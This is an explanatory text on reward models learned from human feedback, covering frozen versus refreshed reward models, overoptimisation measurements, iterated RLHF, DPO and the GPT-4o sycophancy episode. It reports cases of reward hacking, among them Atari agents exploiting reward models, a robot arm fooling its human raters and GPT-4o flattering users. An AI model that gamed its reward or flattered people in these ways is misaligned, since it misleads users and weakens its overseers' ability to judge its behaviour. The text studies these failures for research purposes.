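In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them. This led to extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events. Christiano and colleagues explain that the situations the policy encounters change during training, so a model fitted to early clips captures only part of the true reward.

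Clips of an untrained Pong player show many lost points and few won, so a reward model fitted to them can learn that a ball behind the agent's paddle is bad without learning that a ball behind the opponent's paddle is good. An agent with that reward gets as much from an endless volley as from winning, which would explain the Pong result. More training would not help, because the agent already avoids everything the model penalises.

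This ablation combines two problems, since the reward model was frozen and its labels came from very poor play. A frozen model whose labels included good play might have worked better.

### A model from a successful run

Ibarz and colleagues found that training on a frozen reward model brought no significant benefit in any of the nine games they tested. They took each model from the best run with the full schedule of 6,800 labels, then trained a new agent on it for 50 million steps. The new agent should have had an advantage, since it began with a reward model that the first agent had only at the end.

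Agents trained with a frozen reward model did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In the one run of each game that Ibarz and colleagues plotted, the predicted reward rose sharply while the game's own score collapsed.

The researchers had added these three games to their test set because they are hard to explore. Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye also give points rarely, so many pairs of clips contain no points and the model learns little from them. Ibarz and colleagues attribute the exploits partly to poor timing in the learned reward. For example, if the model gives some reward for the moments before the agent picks up an object, the agent may earn more by lingering next to the object than by taking it. This error hardly shows over 1,000 steps of ordinary play, because an ordinary player doesn't linger.

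The first agent had done well with the same reward model, or an earlier version of it. While that agent was training, the annotator could mark down an exploit as soon as it took up a noticeable share of the agent's behaviour. Those corrections covered the exploits the first agent had found, but a new agent can explore differently and find others. Ibarz and colleagues also saw scores drop while the predicted reward rose during normal training, but these drops were temporary. They found persistent reward hacking only when the feedback was frozen.

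A frozen reward model can be good enough if it already describes the task well. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tested agents that kept training on a reward model frozen after an initial phase. This worked when the model had captured the true reward, but when it hadn't, as in a small test environment called Absent Supervisor, the agent exploited the model and its performance collapsed. An engineer may not be able to tell the two cases apart from the predicted reward.

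### Measuring overoptimisation

To measure how much training a frozen reward model can support, researchers need to know the policy's true quality at many points during training. Asking people each time would be very expensive, so Gao and colleagues replaced them with a large "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the team fitted smaller *proxy* reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised language models against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

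They measured how far a policy $\pi$ had moved from its starting point $\pi_{\text{init}}$ by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y\mid x)}\right], \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

If the new policy's answers are typically 100 times as probable as they were at the start, the divergence is log 100, or about 4.6 *nats*, the unit for natural logarithms.

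The team compared reinforcement learning with *best-of-n sampling*, which generates $n$ answers from the starting policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. For best-of-n, the divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which gives 5.9 nats for 1,000 answers and 10 for 60,000. The first row of the table gives the formulas that fitted the gold scores, and the other rows follow from them by calculus.

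| | Best-of-n sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in gold reward at distance $d$ | $d(\alpha - \beta d)$ | $d(\alpha - \beta\log d)$ |
| Distance at which the gain is largest | $\alpha/2\beta$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ |
| Largest gain | $\alpha^2/4\beta$ | $\beta e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ |
| Distance at which nothing is left of the gain | 2 times the distance of the peak | about 2.7 times the distance of the peak |

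The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods. Roughly, $\alpha$ describes how quickly the true reward rises at first, and $\beta$ how strongly the reward model's errors bring it back down. Gao and colleagues chose the formulas by trying different forms rather than deriving them from theory. But they chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n$ = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to $n$ = 60,000.

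For reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ was nearly the same for every size of reward model, but larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$. A small change in $\beta$ has a large effect. With $\alpha$ = 1, lowering $\beta$ from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from 20 nats to about 106 and raises the largest gain from 1.8 to 3.1.

More labels also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimisation, though the coefficients followed no simple formula. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Using four times as many labels helped substantially, but going through the same labels four times made no difference. A larger policy started from a higher gold score and gained less, but its score peaked at almost the same divergence.

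The same rise and fall appears with newer kinds of reward. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained a policy on medical questions with a rubric, a written list of criteria that a model uses to grade each answer. The training score climbed to 72 percent, but the gold score peaked at 31.2 percent near step 240 and was lower by step 600. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) used a language model as the judge. Between steps 320 and 460, this judge's rating of the policy rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while a separate gold judge's rating fell from 803 to 502. The paper does not claim that people would have seen a decline, because its gold judge is also a model. The same caution applies to the results of Gao and colleagues.

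### More labels before the freeze

If more labels help, a team could collect a very large number of them and then freeze the model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how far this can go. In their model, the true rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. A data set of $M$ comparisons involves at most $2M$ different answers, and a fraction $p$ of them are suitable for a given prompt. Since the labels reveal nothing about other answers, the best a policy can do is to pick the best of about $2pM$ draws. A policy that may move at most $K$ nats from its starting point faces a second limit, and the smaller of the two decides:

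$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The permitted divergence should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of labels. Ten times as many labels allow only about 2.3 more nats. Letting the policy diverge further risks training it on the reward model's errors.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and data sets of 600 to 300,000 comparisons ($M$). For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2 percent of the variation in the best gold score and $\log M$ explained 99.0 percent, so the two are hard to distinguish from this experiment. Both fitted far better than a gain proportional to $M$, which explained 57.1 percent. Under either of the better fits, extra labels soon bring little improvement. Going from the smallest data set to the largest, a 500-fold increase, raises $\sqrt{\log M}$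 by only 40 percent.

All of these labels compared answers from the starting policy, so they show what a team gains by labelling more before training, not what it would gain by putting the same effort into labelling a later policy's answers. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) suggests that labelling later answers can help much more. Its algorithm updates the reward model and the language model as human-style choices arrive, and with fewer than 20,000 labels it matched ordinary offline RLHF with 200,000. However, the algorithm also estimates the reward model's uncertainty, uses that estimate to choose its questions, and adds a small positive amount to each reward signal, so the result does not show that updating alone produces the tenfold reduction in labels. The paper's larger figure, a thousandfold reduction at a million labels, is an extrapolation.

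### Repeated rounds

Between a frozen model and a continually updated one lies *iterated* RLHF, in which a team freezes the reward model for one round of training, collects new labels on the resulting policy, and fits the model again. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the benefit. If a policy covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in each,

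$$R = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k)$$

The $k$ rounds add $\beta d\log k$ to the final gold reward. They do not help with errors that reduce $\alpha$, such as random noise in the scores. The formula also implies that four rounds could reach a peak four times as high as one round, because each round would repeat the first round's gain. Gao and colleagues expected this pattern to fail beyond some number of rounds.

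In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model in place of people. The policy had 410 million parameters, and most of the learned reward models had 70 million. In each round, the gold model compared pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions. After one round, policies that had moved more than about 200 nats from their starting point collapsed to negative gold scores. After four rounds, with the policy reset to the same starting point each time, gold scores stayed positive even at such distances. The gap between the learned reward models' scores and the gold scores shrank with each round, but the improvement levelled off after the third, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

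Part of this benefit could come from having more labels. Wolf and colleagues got the best results by pooling the labels from all rounds, so the last reward model had four times as much data as the first. But they also trained reward models on only the newest labels, which kept the amount of data constant. These models did worse than the pooled ones but still far better than a single round. This is good evidence that labels on the current policy's answers are more useful than the same number of labels on an older policy's answers.

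The result was different when each round continued from the previous policy. A policy that had overoptimised in the first two rounds did not recover, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in rounds three and four, even though the reward model had new labels by then. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to falling entropy, which left few alternative answers for a better reward model to reinforce. Starting each round partway between the previous round's initial and final policies improved the average, but the runs that had overoptimised most still did not recover.

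Gao and colleagues' prediction assumes that each round of training moves the policy further from its starting point. In Wolf and colleagues' experiment, however, the reliable method was to restart the policy from that point each round and keep only the improved reward model.

### Remedies that need no new labels

The most common remedy is to charge the policy for moving away from its starting point. With a penalty weight $\lambda$, the reward for an answer becomes

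$$\hat r(x,y) - \lambda\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y\mid x)}$$

and the best policy under this reward is proportional to $\pi_{\text{init}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\hat r(x,y)/\lambda}$. Suppose the reward model overrates one answer by 2. With $\lambda$ = 1, that error multiplies the answer's odds by 7.4 compared with a correctly scored one. With $\lambda$ = 4 it multiplies them by 1.6, but a deserved advantage of 2 then counts for just as little. The penalty cannot tell a mistake from a real improvement.

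Gao and colleagues' measurements are consistent with this. The penalty made training settle at a smaller divergence but did not improve the gold score at any given divergence. They compare its effect to that of stopping early, and warn that the result may depend on their settings. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) reports that the penalty can reduce reward hacking significantly but restricts what the policy can learn. A weak penalty does little. Wolf and colleagues used a weight of 0.0001, so the penalty for a policy 200 nats from its starting point was only 0.02.

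A second remedy is an ensemble of reward models. If three models give an answer scores of 5, 1 and 0, their average is 2, while a cautious rule that takes the lowest score gives 0, so an answer scores well under that rule only if all three models score it well. Averaging seems to add little, since Wolf and colleagues found no significant gain from averaging the reward models of successive rounds. They also found that both averaging and the cautious rule did better with larger reward models. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), whom they cite, concluded that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it.

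An ensemble helps when its members make different mistakes, but networks fitted to the same labels share the gaps in those labels. Christiano and colleagues' ablation removed only the later labels, so the Pong agent that played endless volleys was still training on the average of three networks. None of the three had been trained on enough winning play to correct the others.

Early stopping is the simplest remedy, but a team has to know when to stop. In the experiments with a gold model, researchers can find the peak by plotting the gold score. A team that has only the proxy sees a score that keeps rising. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes warning signs that a team can compute without labels, such as the reward model's uncertainty about the answers it is scoring. These may indicate that the policy's answers have become unlike the reward model's training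 data, but not whether people would like them. The team could find out by asking people to compare the latest answers with earlier ones, but it would then be collecting new labels and may as well use them to update the reward model.

Some recent methods update the reward model during training, but without new human judgments. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) adjusts it at each step using answers the current policy just wrote. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives it the policy's internal states so that it can adapt as they change. The second paper also shows a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. Such methods may make a sudden increase in apologies easier to detect. But if the original labels never showed whether people want an apology in a given case, updating on the policy's own answers cannot add that information.

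### What online feedback requires

Ibarz and colleagues concluded that human feedback throughout training is effective at preventing reward hacking in Atari games. The frozen-model experiment supports this, but under favourable conditions. Its labels must have been synthetic, because each frozen model came from the best of several runs and each experiment with human labels had only one run. Synthetic labels come from a program that reads the game's score, so they are immediate and always penalise an exploit if the clip shows it hurting the score.

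People have to see the exploit before their feedback can correct it. In the last 5 million steps of one of Christiano and colleagues' Atari runs, people are scheduled to compare about 200 pairs of clips, or 400 clips in total. If the program picks clips at random, a behaviour that takes up 1 percent of the agent's time appears in about four of them, while one that takes up 0.01 percent will probably not appear at all. Missing such a rare behaviour hardly matters in Atari, because the behaviour barely affects the score, but it would matter if the behaviour were a robot dropping something heavy.

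People giving feedback also have to recognise bad behaviour when they see it. The robot that held its gripper in front of the camera fooled the people watching it, and their labels trained the reward model to score that behaviour highly. Gao and colleagues point out that their curves leave out this source of error. Their gold model is correct by definition, so its labels never favour an answer that only appears good.

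Even annotators who see everything may reward the wrong thing. In Ibarz and colleagues' runs with human labels, annotators of Pong and Breakout cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes benefit from letting the ball drop because the restart offered an easy hit. In Montezuma's Revenge, the annotators' penalty for deaths made the agent passive. Annotators also preferred clips in which an agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, which trapped some agents in repetitive, fruitless behaviour. Labels kept arriving throughout these runs, but they caused the problem instead of correcting it. This limits the claim that reward hacking persisted only under frozen feedback.

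Updating a reward model helps only if the new data are more accurate than the model's current predictions. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, the agents received an observed reward that they could exploit. The researchers had to freeze the reward model in their comparison because a model that kept learning from that reward would have learned the exploit too.

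Finally, corrections have to arrive while the policy can still use them. The Atari agents could play badly for a while and then recover. Wolf and colleagues' language models often could not recover, even though new labels arrived every round. Each round lasted 6,000 training steps on a fixed reward model, long enough for a policy to overoptimise and lose most of its variety before the next labels arrived.

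## Updating reward models for language models in rounds

The first large experiments with human feedback on language models used a continuous loop much like the Atari one, which the researchers then abandoned. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, on four tasks. Two were to continue a passage of fiction, one cheerfully and the other with vivid physical description. The other two were to summarise news articles and Reddit posts.

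### A continuous loop for text

Freelancers working through Scale AI, a data-labelling company, saw four answers to the same prompt and picked the best. In the *offline* version of the experiment, all the answers came from the original language model, and the reward model stayed frozen once the policy began training. In the *online* version, people kept judging the current policy's answers during training. The team refitted the reward model 19 times while the policy wrote 2 million answers, about once every 100,000. Each refit started from the original language model and made one pass through all the labels collected so far. Training paused if the labels fell behind schedule, whereas the Atari policies of Christiano and colleagues never paused to wait for labels.

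For the two style tasks, 5,000 labels were enough and online collection made no difference. For summaries, with 60,000 labels, judges preferred the online policy to the offline one on 64 percent of Reddit posts (71 percent according to the paper's introduction) and 65 percent of news articles. Differences of this size between single runs may be chance. In the same results, the Reddit policy trained with 60,000 labels lost to one trained with 30,000 on 60 percent of posts, and extra labels should not do that much harm.

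The loop was also hard to operate. A bug in any of the three processes broke the whole run, and the team often had to switch to offline training to find it. Scale AI tested its labellers with questions whose answers it already knew, but by the time it identified a poor labeller, the reward model might already have trained on some of that person's labels. The researchers often discovered a drop in quality only after a run had finished.

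One such problem was that the summarising policies learned to copy, taking whole sentences from the source 71 percent of the time for Reddit and 98 percent for news. Labellers preferred these extracts to human-written summaries on 96 percent of posts and 84 percent of articles. Copied sentences are usually accurate and copying is quick to check, so some labellers probably relied on that check. The researchers had wanted something closer to a real summary, but did not notice the mismatch in time because labels arrived and took effect so quickly, and new labels kept reinforcing it.

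Ziegler and colleagues concluded that it would be better to collect labels in batches and freeze the reward model while the policy trains.

### Larger batches and closer supervision

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, followed this plan with larger models. They hired labellers through a freelancing site and two labelling companies, trained them first and paid them by the hour. Each labeller wrote down what the summaries seemed to mean before reading the original post, which exposed ambiguities that are easy to miss afterwards. The researchers answered questions in a shared chat room and dismissed the labellers who did worst. On one set of comparisons, labellers agreed with researchers 77 percent of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73 percent.

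The project trained four reward models in succession, each on all the labels collected so far. Adding up the paper's label counts gives about 10,800 comparisons for the first, then 41,900, 47,100 and 64,700. The first was trained only on comparisons of human-written summaries and summaries from a model trained to imitate them. For the fourth, about 23 percent of the comparisons included a summary from a policy trained with reinforcement learning. The team chose which policies to sample as it went along.

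Labellers' standards can also change during a project that lasts for months. To check for this, the team included comparisons between summaries from the same imitation-trained model and the human-written summaries in most batches. A shift in labellers' preference between the two would have suggested that their standards had changed, but the preference stayed roughly constant.

People preferred the final 1.3-billion-parameter policy's summaries to the human-written ones 61 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for an imitation-trained model ten times larger. This shows the value of human feedback but is little evidence about the effect of collecting it in batches, because the team had also changed the labelling procedure, the model size and parts of the algorithm since 2019. Human judges also confirmed overoptimisation, finding that summaries got worse when a policy was trained too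 hard against a third-generation reward model.

The training of InstructGPT, OpenAI's model for following written instructions, used fresh answers more sparingly. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*) hired about 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test. The contractors ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, so each ranking gave 6 to 36 pairs. Most of the answers came from models trained only by imitation. A few came from policies trained with reinforcement learning, which already required a reward model, so there must have been at least two generations of it.

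Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of GPT-3, the model it was trained from, 85 percent of the time. That gain came from the whole procedure, including the imitation stage, so most of it may have come from a single round with a good starting policy.

### Weekly refreshes

Anthropic regularly updated its reward models in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). Crowdworkers talked to a language model and chose between two answers at every turn. The team had found that its reward models were less reliable for high-scoring answers, and attributed this to a lack of such answers in the training data. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review, gives the same explanation and calls repeated rounds effective but expensive.

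In each round, the team trained the best policy it could and let crowdworkers talk to it. The team then added the new comparisons to the old ones and trained a new reward model, followed by a new policy. It did this roughly once a week for about five weeks and collected 22,000 comparisons. Reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's answers less varied, so the team offered crowdworkers several policies at once, from different rounds and stages of training.

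To test whether the new labels helped, Bai and colleagues trained two policies with the same settings but different reward models. The first reward model was fitted to about 44,000 comparisons of early answers. The second was fitted to the same number, divided equally between early answers, answers that an older reward model had picked as the best of several (usually 16), and answers from the refreshed policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the second reward model, and the gain did not come from more data, since both reward models used the same number of comparisons. But only a third of the second model's labels came from the weekly rounds, and the team thought its crowdworkers had probably improved over the project. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for labelling better answers than for updating weekly.

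New labels also become harder to predict as the policy improves. The final reward model agreed with held-out judgments 74 percent of the time on early answers, 70 percent on the selected ones and 67 percent on those from the refreshed policies.

*Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta collected more than a million comparisons for its chat model in 14 weekly batches. The later batches used answers from better versions of the model, and annotators increasingly rated the two answers as nearly equal. It takes more labels to tell which of two nearly equal answers is better. If each annotator has a 90 percent chance of choosing the better answer, a majority vote of three is wrong about 3 percent of the time, compared with about 43 percent if each has a 55 percent chance.

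| Project | Who labelled | Updates | Whose answers | Evidence on fresh labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, online version | Freelancers through Scale AI | 19 refits within a run | The current policy | Better summaries, but possibly by chance; no gain on style |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Trained, hourly-paid labellers | Four generations | People, imitation-trained models and later policies | Not tested separately |
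| Ouyang and colleagues | About 40 screened contractors | At least two generations | Mostly imitation-trained models | Not tested separately |
| Bai and colleagues | Crowdworkers | Roughly weekly for five weeks | Several policies at once | Preferred with the amount of data held equal |
| *Llama 2* | Meta's annotators | 14 weekly batches of labels | Successively better chat models | More pairs of nearly equal answers |

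### Why rounds suit language models

Comparing two pieces of text takes much longer than comparing two Atari clips, which takes 3 to 5 seconds. Stiennon and colleagues report thousands of labelling hours for about 65,000 training comparisons, and even 2,000 hours would mean nearly two minutes per comparison. If labellers don't have to answer quickly, they can discuss difficult cases, and researchers can remove bad labels before they affect the reward model.

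Training also takes a lot of compute. One reinforcement learning run for the 6.7-billion-parameter summariser took about 320 GPU-days, or one graphics processor running for most of a year. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) gives this compute requirement as the reason for updating the policy only once per large batch of comparisons.

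A gap between rounds also gives a team time to test the reward model before a policy trains on it. Agreement with held-out labels is weak evidence that the model will correctly score the answers produced in training. Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half and fitted a separate reward model to each half. They then trained a policy on one reward model and scored its answers with both. The scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the reward model used in training gave higher scores. The point of divergence indicates roughly how long a policy can safely train in one round. The test cannot detect mistakes that both reward models share, so Bai and colleagues also had people compare policies from different stages of training.

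Between rounds, a team can also change the question it asks annotators. To collect examples of bad behaviour, Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers provoke the model and choose the *more* harmful of two answers. The reward model learned what to avoid, but its training data rarely included a thoughtful reply to a harmful request. Some early policies responded to any hint of displeasure by recommending therapy. More labels of the same kind would not have corrected this, and the team planned to ask people for the best answer instead.

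Updating in rounds leaves the reward model out of date for most of each round. In the Atari runs, a new label began to affect the reward within about a minute, whereas with weekly updates it can take a week, or ten thousand times as long. The harm from this delay depends on how much the policy changes between refits, and there is none if the policy isn't training. The online runs of Ziegler and colleagues averaged 100,000 answers per refit, while Stiennon and colleagues trained for a million answers against one frozen reward model. Training in the second case could therefore exploit errors in the reward model for about ten times as many answers before anyone could correct them.

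### Training without a separate reward model

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) removes the reward model and trains the policy on the comparisons themselves. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, explain how Rafailov and colleagues derived it from ordinary RLHF with a penalty for leaving the starting policy. The best policy under that penalty is proportional to $\pi_{\text{init}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}$, and solving for the reward gives

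$$r(x,y) = \lambda\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y\mid x)} + \lambda\log Z(x)$$

Here $Z(x)$ is the factor that makes the policy's probabilities add up to 1. It depends on the prompt but not on the answer. A policy thus implies a reward for every answer, based on how much more or less probable the answer has become. In the Bradley-Terry formula only the difference between two rewards counts, so $Z(x)$ cancels. The loss for one comparison is

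$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\lambda\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y_w\mid x)}-\lambda\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

This is the reward model's loss with the policy's log-probabilities in place of the reward model's scores. At the start, the two policies are identical, so the predicted chance that a person prefers $y_w$ is 50 percent. Raising it to 73 percent takes a reward gap of 1. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, training has to multiply the odds of $y_w$ over $y_l$ by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, to reach that gap. If $y_w$ is 200 tokens long and the probability of $y_l$ stays the same, each token of $y_w$ has to become only about 5 percent more probable on average.

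With a fixed set of comparisons, DPO is ordinary supervised training. The policy doesn't have to generate answers during training, and the engineer fits one network instead of two.

But offline DPO can't learn from new answers until people have judged them. Stiennon and colleagues trained their summariser on a million of its own summaries, about 15 for every human comparison, because the reward model could score all of them. Bai and colleagues trained their policies partly on 369,000 prompts written by a language model, for which nobody had compared any answers. Offline DPO can't use such prompts. Its implied reward could in principle score a new answer, but the training procedure doesn't use it that way.

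The loss also does little to constrain answers that were never compared. If training halves the probability of both answers in a pair, the loss stays the same, and the freed probability goes to other answers that may be worse than either. Li and Yan note that offline methods, with or without a reward model, are limited by which answers their data cover. A reward model can also score a new answer wrongly, but it lets the policy try that answer and learn from the score.

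In online variants of DPO, the current policy writes new pairs of responses during training, and these must be labeled. If people label them, training has to wait for the labels or reuse old pairs. If a reward model labels them, as in the experiments of Noukhovitch and colleagues, training can continue between human judgments, but the engineer again has to maintain a reward model that can go out of date.

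### Refitting as choices arrive

Some recent work returns to frequent updates to save labels. The strongest measured saving is the tenfold reduction in labels that Asghari and colleagues reported in 2026, but their experiment used simulated choices. A simulated judge answers immediately and keeps the same standard, so the experiment avoided the quality-control problems that led Ziegler and colleagues to prefer batches.

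An algorithm that refits this often also has to choose which answers people compare next. A common principle is *optimism*, which favours answers that might be very good given the data so far. Li and Yan show that this can fail when people only compare answers. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, where A has a true reward of 1 and B and C have 0. An earlier algorithm, VPO, draws both answers in each comparison from the current policy. If the first comparison happens to be between B and C, there is still no data on how either compares with A, and optimism makes VPO favour both B and C. People then keep comparing B with C, which provides no information about A.

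Li and Yan prove that, with probability at least 16 percent, VPO stays far from the best policy for a number of rounds that grows exponentially with $r_{\max}/\lambda$, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. If this ratio is 20, this can last for more than 240 million comparisons.

Comparing each new answer with one from the starting policy is an obvious fix, but it wastes labels when the starting policy is poor. Suppose the starting policy's usual answer deserves a reward of 0 and two new answers deserve 10 and 8. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, people prefer either new answer to the old one more than 99.9 percent of the time, so the labels hardly show which new answer is better. If people compare the two new answers directly, they choose the better one 88 percent of the time.

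Li and Yan therefore compare one answer from the current policy with one from the policy just before it, so the comparison answer improves as the policy does. They prove that the total shortfall from the best policy over $T$ comparisons grows no faster than about $T^{(\lambda+1)/(\lambda+2)}$, apart from factors that don't depend on $T$. Under this bound, halving the average shortfall takes about four times as many comparisons when $\lambda$ is close to zero and eight times as many when $\lambda$ is 1.

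The proof covers a single prompt with a limited list of answers, and the algorithm refits the reward model and finds the best policy exactly after every comparison. The bound grows with the square of the number of possible answers, which is extremely large for a language model. The result is a good reason to choose comparisons differently, but we cannot use it to predict how many labels a real system would save.

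### A new feedback signal in GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon found the updated model *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered them and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. A change to the feedback used in training had contributed to this behaviour. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April and explained what had happened in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

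According to the second post, OpenAI trains such updates with several reward signals at once. This update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that ChatGPT users give to answers. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone but had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also said that user ratings can favour agreeable answers.

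These ratings differ from the labels in the earlier projects. Contractors for Ouyang and colleagues compared several answers to someone else's question, with written instructions and researchers to consult. A ChatGPT user rates a single answer in their own conversation, can choose whether to rate it at all, and may be pleased to hear that they are right. The ratings come from the people the model is supposed to help and describe its recent behaviour, but that doesn't make them an accurate measure of good advice. A policy might also learn to influence its users to get better ratings, though OpenAI's explanation does not require this.

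Before OpenAI released the update, its results looked good in standard evaluations and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the positive results. The trial had much the same weakness as the new reward signal, since both depended on what users liked at the time.

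The posts do not report a version of the update trained without the user ratings, so how much the ratings contributed is unknown. OpenAI later said it would test for sycophancy before release and treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative.

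## What the designer specifies under each kind of reward

A designer who writes a fixed reward function specifies a formula. With a learned reward model, the designer instead specifies a procedure for collecting and modelling people's judgments, and finds out what the model rewards only after running that procedure. For example, OpenAI believed that the user ratings it had added to GPT-4o's training helped cause the model's flattery, though nobody there had written a rule that rewarded it.

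### From a formula to a procedure

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a reward function for programming tasks in under 30 lines of Python. The function saves the model's program next to a file of tests, runs the tests and returns 1.0 if they all pass. It returns 0.0 if any test fails or the run takes longer than three seconds. Anyone reading the code can see that a correct but slow program gets no reward, and can change the time limit by editing one number.

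Nobody can read the Atari reward model of Christiano and colleagues in this way. Its layer sizes imply at least 64,000 weights, and an engineer has no line of code to edit if the model scores an endless volley too highly. To learn what the model rewards, the engineer has to run it on clips and look at the scores.

The team did specify the procedure. They wrote instructions and hired contractors who didn't know the tasks or the algorithm. They kept the clips short, so nobody could judge a plan that took a minute to show results. They also chose the formula for people's answers and the schedule for the questions. A team that used the same instructions with ten-second clips might well end up with a different reward.

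### The instructions for Hopper and Ant

Contractors judging clips of Hopper, a one-legged robot, had two rules. The robot's centre, defined as the joint nearest its pointy end, should move to the right. If two clips were roughly tied on this, the one with the higher centre was better.

Each contractor had to decide what "roughly tied" meant. Suppose one of them ignores differences in distance of up to 15 centimetres. The robot travels 10 centimetres further in clip A than in B, and 10 centimetres further in B than in C, but its centre is highest in C and lowest in A. The contractor then prefers B to A and C to B because of height, but A to C because of distance. No reward function can match all three answers, even though the contractor followed the rules. The fitted model is therefore a compromise that depends on how often each kind of pair comes up.

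Contractors were to judge Ant, the four-legged robot, first by whether it was standing upright and, failing that, by how high its centre was. If both robots were upright, or neither was, the one moving faster to the right was better. When neither robot is upright, the first rule favours the higher one and the second favours the faster one. Contractors had to resolve this conflict themselves, whereas a programmer would have had to decide which rule took priority.

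An instruction can also determine the shape of the reward. In Reacher, a robot arm should hold a green dot close to a red one. Under the contractors' guide, staying at an intermediate distance ranked above being near for a while and far for a while. Suppose one arm spends half the clip on the target and half at a distance of 2, while another stays at a distance of 1. Both average a distance of 1, so a penalty equal to the distance would score them the same. A penalty equal to the squared distance would average 2 for the first arm and 1 for the second, which fits the instruction.

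Some goals can't go into the instructions. The standard reward functions for these robots penalise large torques (the turning forces at the joints), but people can't see torques in a video, so Christiano and colleagues removed that penalty from the tasks. A designer who cared about wear on the motors would have to add a written penalty to the learned reward.

On the other hand, the designer may need to write only one new sentence of instructions to specify a new task. The goal in the Enduro instructions was to overtake as many cars as possible. For the variant in which the agent keeps level with other cars, contractors were instructed to mark down both passing and being passed.

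### What labellers add

Labellers also add preferences of their own. In Enduro, the instructions mentioned only passing cars and being passed, but the contractors also gave credit for progress towards passing a car. This helped because a car driven at random rarely overtakes another. With Ant, the researchers made the helpful addition by putting an upright posture first in the instructions.

In the experiments of Ibarz and colleagues, the annotators' preference for clips that looked like exploration did harm by creating what the paper calls "reward pits", which trapped the agent. For example, an annotator might prefer a clip of the character walking towards a ladder to one of it standing still, and the reward model would learn to reward approaching the ladder. Unless walking away is penalised as much, the agent can get more reward by pacing back and forth than by climbing. In Enduro, a car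 that keeps gaining on another soon passes it, which may be why similar encouragement worked there.

Demonstrations by an expert player guided exploration more reliably. Without them, agents trained on comparisons made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye.

The designer also specifies changes to the environment. Ibarz and colleagues hid the ends of games from the agent and had the synthetic labels penalise them instead. In Seaquest, a submarine has to surface for air, but the agent never learned to do so because the reward for staying down and shooting outweighed the small penalty for losing. Comparisons also made it hard to learn how much more the game rewards rescuing divers, since comparing rewards of 10 and 11 produces the same label as comparing 10 and 100.

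### The gain and the loss

In principle, a suitable reward function exists for any task that an agent can do acceptably. Leike and colleagues argue that a designer could take the set of all acceptable histories and reward the agent every few steps as long as its history belongs to that set. But nobody could write out this set for a task like answering emails. Leike and colleagues add that some intentions may have no short, precise definition, so a designer would have to learn them from people. The main advantage of a reward model is that it can learn these intentions, and people can also correct it while the agent trains.

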